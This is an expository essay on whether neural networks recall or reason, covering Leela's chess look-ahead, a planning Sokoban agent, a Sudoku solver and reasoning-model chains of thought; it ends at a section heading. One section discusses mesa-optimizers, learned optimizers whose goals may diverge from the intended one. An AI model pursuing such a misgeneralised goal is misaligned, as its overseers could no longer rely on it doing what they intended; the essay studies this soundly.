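Suppose a lever always delivers food, and food is worth 1 to a hungry rat. After long training, the planning controller and the stored-value controller both assign a value of 1 to pressing the lever. Once the rat is full and food is worth 0, planning gives 0 immediately, while the stored value remains 1 until new experience changes it. The stored value is a kind of amortized answer, quick to use but out of date when circumstances change.

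Daw and colleagues proposed that behavior follows whichever controller has less uncertain estimates. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so it should dominate early on. The stored value becomes reliable after many presses, and using it takes almost no computation. This would explain why habits form with long training. The researchers linked planning to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and habit to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deeper inside it.

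Critics think the division is too sharp. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* argues for a gradual range from habitual to controlled behaviour, and *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* objects that there is no coherent theory of how the two systems work or interact. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports experimental evidence that people use stored values but also plan over whole sequences of actions. Someone may decide to drive to work because of an early meeting, then take the usual turns without thinking about them. The turns look like habit, but the person chose the sequence by planning. "Habit" therefore probably covers several processes, only some of which retrieve a stored value.

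### An answer's history

Suppose one student derived the quadratic formula last year and another copied it from a textbook. When they write it down from memory today, both are recalling it. But the first student's answer is also a product of reasoning, just as a trained participant's answer to A + 2 is a product of counting. Whether we call it recalled or reasoned depends on whether we mean the present process or where the answer came from.

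How someone first reached an answer can matter in practice. A student who derived the formula may be able to rebuild it after forgetting a sign, just as Logan's participants could go back to counting. But the student may not manage it, because people can remember a result long after they have forgotten the derivation. Reasoning out an answer also doesn't make it reliable, as the estimates distorted by the canoe show.

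If a position was in a policy network's training data, a search may once have worked out the move that the network now produces immediately. For a new position, no search has worked out a move that the network could recall, so whether its answer counts as recall or reasoning has to depend on what it computes during the forward pass.

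## Search inside a single pass, and search systems that do not search

A system's design is not a reliable guide to whether it recalls its answers or searches for them. Researchers have tested this by measuring the computation itself. Leela's chess network, a policy network that runs once and returns a move, computes future moves within that single pass. A Sudoku solver built to branch and backtrack usually fills in the whole grid before its search begins.

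### How to look inside a forward pass

Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The version of Leela's network in most of these studies has 15 layers and keeps a list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 components called attention heads, which copy information from one square's list to another's. The final score of a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

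Probing tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. A researcher trains a very simple model, the probe, to predict something from the activations alone, such as the move the player will make two turns later. The probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations, so researchers also train a probe on the activations of a network with random weights and compare the results. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information.

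Activation patching tests whether it does. The researcher runs the network on a position, then on a slightly altered one, for instance with a pawn removed. In a third run, on the original position, the researcher replaces the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the network's choice of move changes a lot, it depended on something in those activations. Repeating this for every square and layer shows which squares hold the important information at each layer.

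These studies usually measure the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the right move. If p starts at 50%, lowering the log odds by 1 reduces it to about 27%.

### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied both methods to Leela's policy network, run without tree search. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version of Leela could not.

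In one position, White gives up a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4, the third move counting both sides' turns. A person solving this has to think about h4 before playing the knight to g6. If the network does something similar, patching the activations for h4 should make it less likely to choose the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues found this effect across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands cut the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, cut the log odds by only 0.55.

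In later layers, the third move's square matters less and the first move's square matters more, so information seems to pass from the third to the first. One attention head in layer 12 moves some of this information. Jenner and colleagues switched off only that head's connection from the third move's square to the first move's, one of about 1.5 million such connections in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5. Switching off the head's other 4,095 connections had much less effect.

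Other heads link squares that a particular kind of piece can move between. The rook heads, for example, could let the network compute which squares a rook on h4 would attack while the rook is still on its starting square. Jenner and colleagues tested this on puzzles that continue beyond the third move. They blocked the flow of information out of the square where that move ends, but only in the heads for the piece that would be standing there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

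A probe identified the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

These results are evidence against the claim that every instant answer is recall of something worked out during training. The network computes information about the rook's future position only after it receives the board. This version of Leela was trained to imitate the results of tree searches by an earlier version, which evidently taught it some of the look-ahead those searches used.

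The researchers chose puzzles likely to require looking ahead, so it is unknown how often the network does this in ordinary play. Their selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the final filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

### One line or several

Jenner and colleagues showed look-ahead along one line of play, a knight move followed by a pawn move and then a rook move. They point out that they did not test for search, which would require the network to follow other first moves as well and compare where they lead. Look-ahead can occur without search. A person who sees a forced mate, for example, may not consider any other move.

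Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined how far the look-ahead reaches and whether it covers more than one line. In most types of longer puzzle, patching the square of the fifth move also made the right first move less likely. A probe could still identify the seventh move's square slightly better than it could in a random network. The limit for this network, which has only 15 layers, seems to be about seven moves.

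The effect was strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else, as in the knight sacrifice. It was weakest when the player's next move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found responded to the sacrifice pattern both at the start of a line and further along it. The routine looks like a general procedure because it works on any square and at several depths, but its heavy dependence on the type of capture also suggests a learned pattern. Cruz concludes that the experiments do not establish whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

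To test whether the network considers alternative lines, Cruz collected 609 positions in which it gave two first moves roughly equal probability, each with its own follow-up. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. The probabilities of all moves add up to one, so making one first move less likely makes the other more likely. The result therefore shows that the network looks ahead along two lines at once and that both affect its choice, but not that it has a separate step for comparing them.

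A study of a newer Leela network is consistent with this. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation down into features, many with a recognisable meaning, such as "a square that the opponent's rook defends". For each of the network's top two moves, they found the 100 features that most influenced the move's probability. The two lists shared only about 13 features, so the network evaluates the moves largely separately and in parallel. This is partly because the network is designed to compute each move's score from the squares where that move starts and ends. The overlap roughly doubled when both moves started from the same square.

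One position shows how this evaluation differs from playing a line out. White can checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. A tree search that tries the queen move applies the rules and finds that the game is over, whether or not there is a pawn on g2. The network instead weighs the mate against its estimates of what needs defending.

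Together, these two studies show that the network scores several moves in parallel, with some look-ahead along at least two lines, which is a limited form of search. Nobody has shown that the network uses its results from one line to choose which line to follow next, as a tree search does.

### Winning moves that the network finds and drops

Even when the look-ahead works, the network may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move Leela's network ranked highest after each layer by skipping the remaining layers and feeding the activations into the output stage. In one mate-in-two position, the early layers ranked captures highest, layer 9 a check and layer 12 a quiet rook move. The winning knight sacrifice ranked highest only in the full network's output. The network scores every move at every layer, so a change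 in the ranking doesn't show that it tested a move and rejected it, even though the sequence resembles a player trying out one idea after another.

In many other puzzles, the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues used the same filters as Jenner and colleagues and collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead of the solution.

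The look-ahead still worked in the unsolved puzzles. Patching showed the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network's value output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the other move in 97% of cases.

Sandmann and colleagues traced the problem to a learned preference for safe play. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats, while the later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and limiting the opponent's threats. The researchers countered this preference by adding a fixed adjustment to the activations in one late layer, which made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

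On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than bring back suppressed answers. The winning move in a puzzle is often an attacking one, so a push towards attack will find some of these moves even where the network had not worked them out. Better results on puzzles don't guarantee better play, as the puzzle-trained Leela network of Miłosz and colleagues showed.

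The training targets don't explain why the preference overrides the solution, because the search that generates them put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move when Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the forgotten puzzles. A preference for safety is probably sensible in most positions, but the network also applies it in some where it is wrong. This conflict resembles the competition between planning and habit that Daw and colleagues proposed for animals, but it happens within one forward pass. Because the preference can override the solution, a wrong instant answer doesn't prove that the network failed to look ahead.

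### Plans in a Sokoban network

Researchers have found something closer to complete plans in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the level impossible to finish.

The network in these studies learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of what its moves do. It runs its three main layers three times before each move and keeps its activations from one move to the next. Unlike Leela's network, it can therefore continue developing a plan over several moves.

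Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and sometimes changed when the first version ran into an obstacle. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps.

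They also showed that the agent acts on these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the activations so that the plan avoided the short route and started along the long one. Changing the agent's own planned path in the last layer made it take the long route in 98.8% of levels, and changing a box's path worked in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1%. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples of plans improving.

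Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguished more sharply between having a plan and searching. They defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the best. A probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened, which was strong evidence that the network had a plan. But they could not find several plans in the network at the same time, or any value attached to each. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

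They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The network has a fixed amount of computation for each move, and it learned during training to get more computation by making extra moves.

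Several of the same researchers later found the competing plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, discovered that the network keeps a set of maps of the board, each standing for one direction of movement. A high value on the "down" map means that a box on that square will move down. The network builds a plan on these maps in four steps:

1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes and the targets.
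2. It extends each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. If a path hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which leaves room for another path.
4. If two paths lead away from the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

To check the last step, the researchers built a level with two equally good paths. Both appeared on the maps at first, but within two moves one had suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both paths stayed active.

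This network therefore generates alternatives and chooses among them, which is a basic form of search. Its method of choosing is crude, because it usually takes the first path that connects a box to a target, without calculating how good each path is. Similarly, in Logan's account of practice, the fastest process supplies the answer. Shorter paths tend to connect sooner, so the network's choice is normally sensible.

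### The worry about learned optimizers

Findings like these bear on a worry in AI safety. Training searches the possible settings of a network's weights for one that scores well. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the resulting network might contain an optimizer of its own, which they called a mesa-optimizer. Training would shape its goal only indirectly, by rewarding behaviour. The goal could therefore match the intended one on the training examples but differ elsewhere, and the network might then competently pursue the wrong goal.

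Taufeeque and colleagues present the Sokoban network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer. Training penalized every step, but the values on the network's maps do not depend on path length. The network favors short paths only because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless here, and the network's only goal is to get boxes onto targets. The evidence from Leela shows less, because a network can use look-ahead to choose a move without having a goal separate from the habits it learned in training.

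### A solver that was built to search

*Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, by Aleksey Komissarov, describes the opposite case. His Sudoku solver keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell, and a network crosses digits off. If cells remain undecided, the solver guesses a digit for one of them and continues, backtracking if it reaches a contradiction. An exact checker tests each finished grid, so the solver never outputs a wrong one.

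On 180 standard puzzles with a 6×6 grid, the first pass alone left exactly one digit in every empty cell, so there was nothing left to search, even though the design suggests step-by-step deduction. Komissarov then tried 180 harder puzzles, with 14 clues instead of 20. He compared a basic search, which starts again after every contradiction, with one that backtracks and remembers the wrong grids it has already found. The basic search produced wrong grids 74,864 times and the second 50 times, but both solved the same 137 puzzles. Changing the number of search rounds made no difference.

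In all 43 failures, the first pass had crossed off a digit that the solution needed. The solver can only remove digits, so later search could not restore it. In the 137 puzzles it solved, the first pass had kept every digit the solution needed.

Extra computation did help when Komissarov used it differently. He ran the network eight times, each time relabelling the digits at random (every 1 might become a 4, for example), then reversed the relabelling and kept every digit that survived in at least one run. The solver then got all 180 puzzles right. Running the network eight times on the unchanged puzzle made no difference. So test-time compute can improve an answer by cancelling out a network's biases, without improving the search.

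The solver behaves this way because its training target for the first pass was the whole solution, since each puzzle has only one. A network that learned this task perfectly would need only one pass.

The solver may still be deducing its answers rather than recalling old grids, though not in the part of the system designed for deduction. Memory could explain its results on the 6×6 board, where every test solution is a rearranged version of some training solution. Komissarov's full-size 9×9 puzzles had no such overlap. After training with shuffled digits, the solver got 96.5% of them right, and its first pass settled about 95% of the empty cells. Each pass also runs the network's layers several times, which leaves room for a chain of deductions inside it. Komissarov measured the output of each pass but did not trace the steps within it.

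Search did matter in a second kind of puzzle, where each point in a network of 40 must be given one of three colours so that no two connected points match. The first pass settled only 1.4% of the points. Backtracking solved more puzzles than starting again in all three training runs, by 0.3, 4.5 and 3.8 percentage points. These gains are small compared with the differences between runs, whose accuracy ranged from about 5% to 32%.

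The contrast arises because swapping two colours everywhere turns one valid colouring into another. At the start, any point could therefore be any colour, and the solver cannot rule anything out until it makes a choice. In Sudoku, the clues remove this freedom.

The experiments are small. Komissarov is the paper's only author, and AI agents working under his direction designed and ran the experiments and drafted the paper. An ordinary backtracking program solves the Sudoku puzzles in less than a millisecond. The result doesn't apply to every system built around search. AlphaZero, for example, depends on its search because one pass over a chess position often isn't enough to decide which move to play.

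## Chains of thought as search or as learned routine

A reasoning model is harder to classify than AlphaZero or the Sudoku solver because it has no separate search program. A single network writes the whole chain of thought, producing each token (a word or part of a word) with a forward pass. Yet over the course of the chain, the model can propose an approach, reject it and try another. Once it has written that an attempt failed, that statement is part of the input to every later pass and can change what the model writes next.

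Training could produce such text in two ways. It could amortize answers, so that the model learns which solutions go with which questions, and the text mostly leads up to a solution the model would have given anyway. Or it could amortize a way of searching, so that the model learns to try things, notice failures and go back, and reaches the solution only by doing so.

In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. If the numbers are 4, 6 and 7 and the target is 34, a model that has amortized answers writes 4 × 7 + 6 because it has learned to associate numbers like these with that solution. A model that has amortized a way of searching might try 4 + 6 = 10, reject that because neither 10 + 7 nor 10 × 7 makes 34, go back, try 4 × 7 = 28 and finish with 28 + 6. Training fixed this routine of trying and going back, but which attempts fail depends on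 the given numbers.

More time should help a model that has learned to search, but it doesn't improve a stored answer. A model that searches should also handle unfamiliar questions better. We can't tell from the finished text whether a model searched, because it can learn to imitate the look of a search.

### Search written out as text

The most direct way to teach a model to search is to run an ordinary search program, write down every step as text, and train the model to produce such records. Lehnert and colleagues did this in 2024 with Searchformer, a transformer that finds routes through mazes. Their search program was A*, which ranks the cells it could explore next by

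f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the number still to go. In a maze, h can be the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* always explores the cell with the lowest f.

Suppose the start is at (0, 0), the goal is at (3, 0), and the free cells next to the start are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Cell (1, 0) has g = 1 and h = 2, so f = 3, while (0, 1) has g = 1 and h = 4, so f = 5. A* therefore explores (1, 0) first and, if that is a dead end, turns to (0, 1). The record is then "create 1 0 c1 c2", "create 0 1 c1 c4", "close 1 0 c1 c2", "close 0 1 c1 c4". "Create" puts a cell on the list of places to explore, "close" marks it as explored, and the last two numbers are g and h. When A* leaves the dead end, the record jumps from one cell to another.

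Writing out a search before the route helps more as mazes get larger, but the advantage can be large even at a single size. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained a network of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 examples of 30-by-30 mazes. The network solved 10.0% of new mazes when the examples contained only routes, and 79.9% when they also contained A* records.

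*Stream of Search*, by Gandhi and colleagues, applied the same idea to Countdown with a network of 250 million parameters. Xiang and colleagues later varied how much text such a model could write. Its success rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens, as it should if the model has learned a way of searching. They point to a similar pattern in work by Schultz and colleagues, who trained language models on written-out Monte Carlo tree searches of board games.

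Even isolated mistakes can be useful training material. Xiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ye and colleagues inserted wrong steps into worked solutions, following each wrong step immediately with a signal to go back and then the right step. A small model trained on solutions with wrong steps inserted at a rate of 50% reached 94% accuracy on hard maths problems, compared with 78% after training on correct solutions alone.

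But recording real searches is expensive for problems in ordinary language. When Xiang and colleagues ran Monte Carlo tree search on one difficult maths problem, they judged each partial solution by having a language model complete it 128 times. A single search tree could use 20 million tokens and cost about $100.

### The argument that reasoning models search

Xiang and colleagues argue that the chains of thought of commercial reasoning models look like records of this kind. They compared the chains that OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking produced for the same maths problem. All three returned to earlier points, repeated themselves and sometimes jumped to a thought that didn't follow from the one before. The tree search the team had run with an older Gemini model had the same features when they wrote it out in order. It jumped when the search moved to another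 branch, and it repeated itself because neighbouring branches often made the same point in different words. R1 also stopped often to evaluate its own work, and Flash Thinking once made a mistake while checking and started again from the beginning.

They hypothesize that the developers of these models used examples of search in training and that the models' text resembles those examples, but they don't claim that the models carry out a tree search when they answer. A model can also learn to produce search-like text without such examples. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) describes this kind of text as emerging in DeepSeek-R1 during reinforcement learning.

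Xiang and colleagues also give reasons for putting the search inside one model. An outside program that runs separate attempts repeats a lot of work, which a model with all its earlier attempts in context can avoid. And if a model can search in its own text, further reinforcement learning can change how it searches. They describe this as optimizing over algorithms rather than particular outputs, which is what amortizing a way of searching means. So far, the evidence for this in large models is mostly that their chains of thought resemble search.

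### When a second attempt is better than a fresh one

A model that goes back over a failed attempt uses tokens it could have spent on starting again. Wolf and colleagues worked out when going back is the better use of them. In their theory, a solution is a series of steps, and after each failure the model marks one step as wrong. Each mark makes that step less likely next time:

score(a) = base score(a) − η · m(a)

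where m(a) is the number of marks against step a, and η is how strongly the model reacts to a mark. The scores are logarithms, so every mark divides the odds of taking the step by e^η.

Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong option, and the model picks the right one half the time. Independent attempts succeed about once in a million tries. If the model instead finds the first wrong step after each failure and never takes it again, each failure rules out one of the 20 wrong options along the correct path, so the model succeeds by the 21st attempt at the latest. Wolf and colleagues prove that a similar gain remains when the model finds the first mistake only some of the time. The number of attempts then grows roughly with the number of steps times the number of options, while for independent sampling it grows exponentially with the number of steps.

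If the model finds only late mistakes, the gain disappears. In the same example, suppose it marks only steps in the second half until it has ruled out every wrong one there. Its chance of getting the first step right then stays the same for about the first 1,000 attempts, because ruling out one ending to a solution that starts with a mistake leaves all the other solutions that start with the same mistake. Rewarding steps is also risky, because making a wrong step more likely always lowers the chance of success.

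The theory also suggests why reinforcement learning might produce this behaviour. Suppose a mark falls on the first wrong step with probability p and otherwise on the last right one. For a model that adds one more attempt to those it has already made, the best reaction to a mark is η = log(p / (1 − p)). At p = 0.8 each mark divides the odds by 4, and at p = 0.5 marks carry no information, so the model should ignore them. This picture of training is idealized, and Wolf and colleagues don't analyse a real reinforcement learning algorithm.

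Real models only partly meet the theory's conditions. In arithmetic and equation problems with one planted error, a 4-billion-parameter model identified exactly the first wrong step in a fair share of cases. But the theory also assumes that a model never restarts from a point it has already ruled out, and real models do. Wolf and colleagues found reasoning models looping, and attribute many failed chains of thought to this. A chain that keeps returning to the same dead end has no advantage over a fresh sample, even though it looks like search.

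### The case for learned routine

Kambhampati and colleagues instead interpret this reinforcement learning as moving the testing of candidates into the generator. They cite a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that intelligence consists of making this shift. The trained model writes the kind of text that tended to come before right answers in training, but the training doesn't require that text to describe how the model gets its answer.

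The usual reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the final answer, so a chain of thought full of mistakes gets the same reward as a sound one if both end in the right answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, tended to mix English and Chinese in its chains. DeepSeek gave the released model, R1, additional training to reduce this, so some of R1's readability comes from that training.

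Kambhampati and colleagues also object to DeepSeek's report of an "aha moment", in which a model seemed to realize something partway through a problem. They argue that a person who says "aha" is reporting a change of mind, whereas the model's next pass differs from the last only in having one more token in its input. This objection is weaker than it looks, because one token can make a large difference. If writing "wait" makes a model more likely to recheck its previous line, the word helps it go back, whether or not it reports a change of mind.

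Their claim concerns what a reader can learn from the text, which is narrower than their paper's title suggests. They exempt calls to outside tools and research on how the text helps the model itself, such as work by Bogdan and colleagues (2025). They also speculate that the text serves as a scaffold that helps the model fit the solutions.

### Records that belong to another maze

The strongest evidence for the routine view comes from mazes, where a program can check every step. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a program that replays a record of an A* search and rejects it at the first illegal operation, such as exploring a wall or closing a cell that was never on the open list. When their model solved a maze of the type it had trained on, its entire record was valid 97.7% of the time.

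The agreement was weaker on harder mazes. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on 50,000 mazes whose A* records had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, the model found a correct route 67.8% of the time, and 87.9% of those routes came after a valid record. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found a correct route only 16.2% of the time, and nearly half of those routes came after a faulty record.

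They then replaced the A* record in each training example with one from an unrelated maze, while keeping each maze paired with its own correct route. If such records help because models learn a procedure from them, this swap should have severely hurt performance. The table gives the share of new mazes the models solved. "Corridors" are mazes without loops, "random walls" are grids with walls placed at random, and "caves" have open chambers and loops.

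| Trained on | Tested on | Routes only | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | Corridors | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped records did at least as well as those trained on correct records in all four comparisons, although none of their correct routes followed a valid record. On one other type of corridor maze, the model trained on correct records was slightly ahead, by 54.0% to 52.6%. Mixing the two kinds of record gave worse results than using either alone. As Valmeekam and colleagues raised the share of swapped records in a smaller training set, accuracy first fell and then recovered. They conclude that consistency in the records matters more than correctness.

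Reinforcement learning on correct routes didn't restore the connection between the record and the route. On corridors, accuracy rose to 99.5% for the swapped model and 89.6% for the model trained on correct records. For the model trained on correct records of random-wall mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after fine-tuning an existing language model with 8 billion parameters.

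### What the swapped records leave open

A single illegal operation makes a record invalid, even if the record runs to thousands of tokens. With a test this strict, 97.7% is very close agreement, and it suggests that on familiar mazes the first model was carrying out A* or something that produces the same text. An invalid record doesn't rule out search, since a model that learned to skip obvious dead ends would break the rules of A* and might search better as a result.

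The swapped models are harder to explain, since text about the wrong maze helped them as much as text about the right one. They may have used the extra computation. Each token adds a forward pass, and later passes can read the activations of earlier ones, so a network could work on the maze it was given while writing about a different one. Valmeekam and colleagues checked the records and the routes but didn't look at activations, so this remains a guess.

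If it is right, it has a limit. Activations feed only into higher layers, so before the model starts writing the route, a calculation that never appears in the text can't have more successive steps than the network has layers. Writing down partial results allows more steps, but only if the text is about the problem. A 30-by-30 maze may be small enough not to need them, since joining short stretches of path in pairs, as in the five-cup problem, would cover all 900 cells in ten rounds. For problems without such a shortcut, irrelevant text shouldn't be able to replace the missing steps, so the content of the chain of thought should matter.

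Researchers can also test whether particular steps matter by cutting off a chain of thought at different points and having the model finish it many times. Wolf and colleagues did this with two small versions of DeepSeek-R1 on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, cutting about every 1,000 tokens. The success rate generally rose in stages, with some reversals, in chains that had reached the right answer, but stayed low and fluctuated in chains that had failed. They then split the smaller model's successful chains where it corrected itself. Most of the resulting segments barely changed the success rate, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot.

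The model's weights were the same throughout, so these differences come from what it had written. A few passages accounted for most of them, as one would expect of a search that spends most of its time on attempts that lead nowhere. A reader can find such a passage convincing without understanding why it helped, so Kambhampati and colleagues' warning about reading chains of thought as a record of the computation still holds. But only results from tasks like the mazes support the stronger conclusion that the content makes no difference.

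### Copying searches and checking answers

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) shows that teaching a model to search by training it on records of successful searches often makes poor use of both examples and computing time. The paper compares two ways of learning from n examples. A copying method trains on n correct chains of thought from an expert. A verifier-based method takes n of the model's own attempts, each scored for how well it did, and uses them for reinforcement learning or to choose among several answers at test time.

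The score is the number of tokens left in a budget of H once the model has found the answer, so it rewards both accuracy and speed. Leaving out constants, the worst-case shortfalls compared with the best expert are

copying: H/√n  verifier-based: H/n

With a budget of 10,000 tokens and 10,000 examples, these come to 100 and 1. With 40,000 of each, they come to 200 and 1. Copying therefore falls further behind as the token budget grows, even when the number of examples grows by the same factor.

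The reason is that correct solutions to the same problem vary widely, with some reaching the answer directly and others trying several approaches first. A model that copies them has to learn the whole mixture, including the detours, from a limited number of examples. With a verifier, training can concentrate on the model's own attempts that went well. The proof requires the model to make attempts clearly better than its average reasonably often. In the language model that Setlur and colleagues examined, about a quarter of correct solutions met this condition.

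They tested the prediction on competition maths problems with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The copying models learned from sequences of wrong solutions followed by a right one, much like a written-out search. In the verifier-based method, the original model wrote several separate solutions and a trained scoring model picked one. With the same amount of training data, this method reached the same accuracy with an eighth of the tokens at test time. It also outscored s1, a model trained to copy chains of thought from one of Google's reasoning models.

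Copying was 2.1 percentage points more accurate on problems whose correct solutions were all very similar, but 4.7 points less accurate on those whose correct solutions varied most. This fits Xiang and colleagues' view that a network can learn textbook steps directly, while hard problems need exploration.

The maths experiment doesn't compare two training methods alone, because the system that picks among solutions still searches when it answers. In a simpler artificial task, Setlur and colleagues compared copying with reinforcement learning directly, and reinforcement learning outperformed copying as the token budget grew. Their proof also assumes an expert whose solutions are close to what the model could already write, so it doesn't cover distillation from a much stronger teacher.

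### A question-asking strategy that transferred

*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (October 2026) bears more directly on the difference between amortizing answers and amortizing a way of searching. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues trained a small language model to play Twenty Questions, once with a chain of thought before each question and once without.

A good question has high expected information gain, meaning that its answer should remove a lot of uncertainty. If 200 animals are equally likely, a question whose answer is yes for half of them gains log 2, or 0.69 nats. A question whose answer is yes for only 20 gains 0.33 nats. A program can search for good questions during the game by listing possible animals, proposing several questions and calculating the gain from each. One method that does this took 2,376 seconds per game.

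Kriz and colleagues moved the calculation into training. Whenever the small model proposed a question, a larger model estimated how likely each answer would be for each of 200 animals, and the question's expected information gain became the reward. After training, the small model took 38.9 seconds per game and played without a list of animals.

Both versions were trained only on animals, then also played with plants, celebrities and countries. The version that asked questions directly did better than the untrained model on animals, celebrities and countries but worse on plants. The version trained with a chain of thought solved the most games in each of the four categories. Within 20 questions, it identified 43.3% of animals that hadn't been targets in training, 40.7% of plants and 17.3% of celebrities.

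Extra thinking time can't be the whole explanation. Turning on reasoning lowered the untrained model's success rate in every category. When Kriz and colleagues let the directly trained model reason during the games, it still solved fewer than the model trained with reasoning. The skill that transferred best was therefore one the model had learned to use in its chain of thought.

The study doesn't show what that was. The reward scored only the question, so the model need not have used the text to compare several questions. Text can also help for other reasons, as it did in Valmeekam and colleagues' mazes. Each version came from a single training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

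The method also had some success on a more realistic task. Kriz and colleagues trained another model to play Twenty Questions about diseases, then had it ask a simulated patient five questions before a separate model chose a diagnosis. The diagnosis was right in 94.7% of dermatology cases involving conditions that had not appeared in training, compared with 90.5% when the untrained model asked the questions. In specialties not covered in training, the figures were 90.2% and 84.8%. Each group had fewer than 100 cases, so the gains were four more patients in dermatology and five more in the other specialties. The comparison didn't include a directly trained model, so it doesn't show whether the chain of thought was responsible.

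A model can also learn a plan without a chain of thought if its world is small and fixed. In another experiment, a model had to identify one of 32 diseases using 25 tests. Which tests were useful depended on a hidden condition, and one test revealed that condition but nothing about the disease. A model rewarded for what it would learn from the next two tests learned to choose this one first. After five tests, its results identified the disease in 75.0% of cases, compared with 30.2% for a model rewarded for the next test alone. But the tests kept the same labels throughout, so the model could have memorized which label to pick first, in which case its plan, though good, would be an amortized answer.

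The strategy learned with a chain of thought also depended on its training cases. Kriz and colleagues trained one model on 100 varied animals and another on 100 mammals, and tested both on animals in general. The model trained on varied animals solved 41.3% of games, and the one trained on mammals solved 16.7%. The mammal-trained model did worse even when the hidden animal was a mammal. "Is it a mammal?" is a good question to ask about an unknown animal, but it had earned almost no reward during that model's training because the answer was always yes.

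## Whether search over learned pieces is reasoning

AlphaZero's search relies on policy and value networks that were fixed before the game began, and a reasoning model likewise builds its chain of thought from steps it learned in training. If using what was learned in training counts as recall, a sceptic can argue that searching over learned pieces is only repeated recall.

### The case for calling it reasoning

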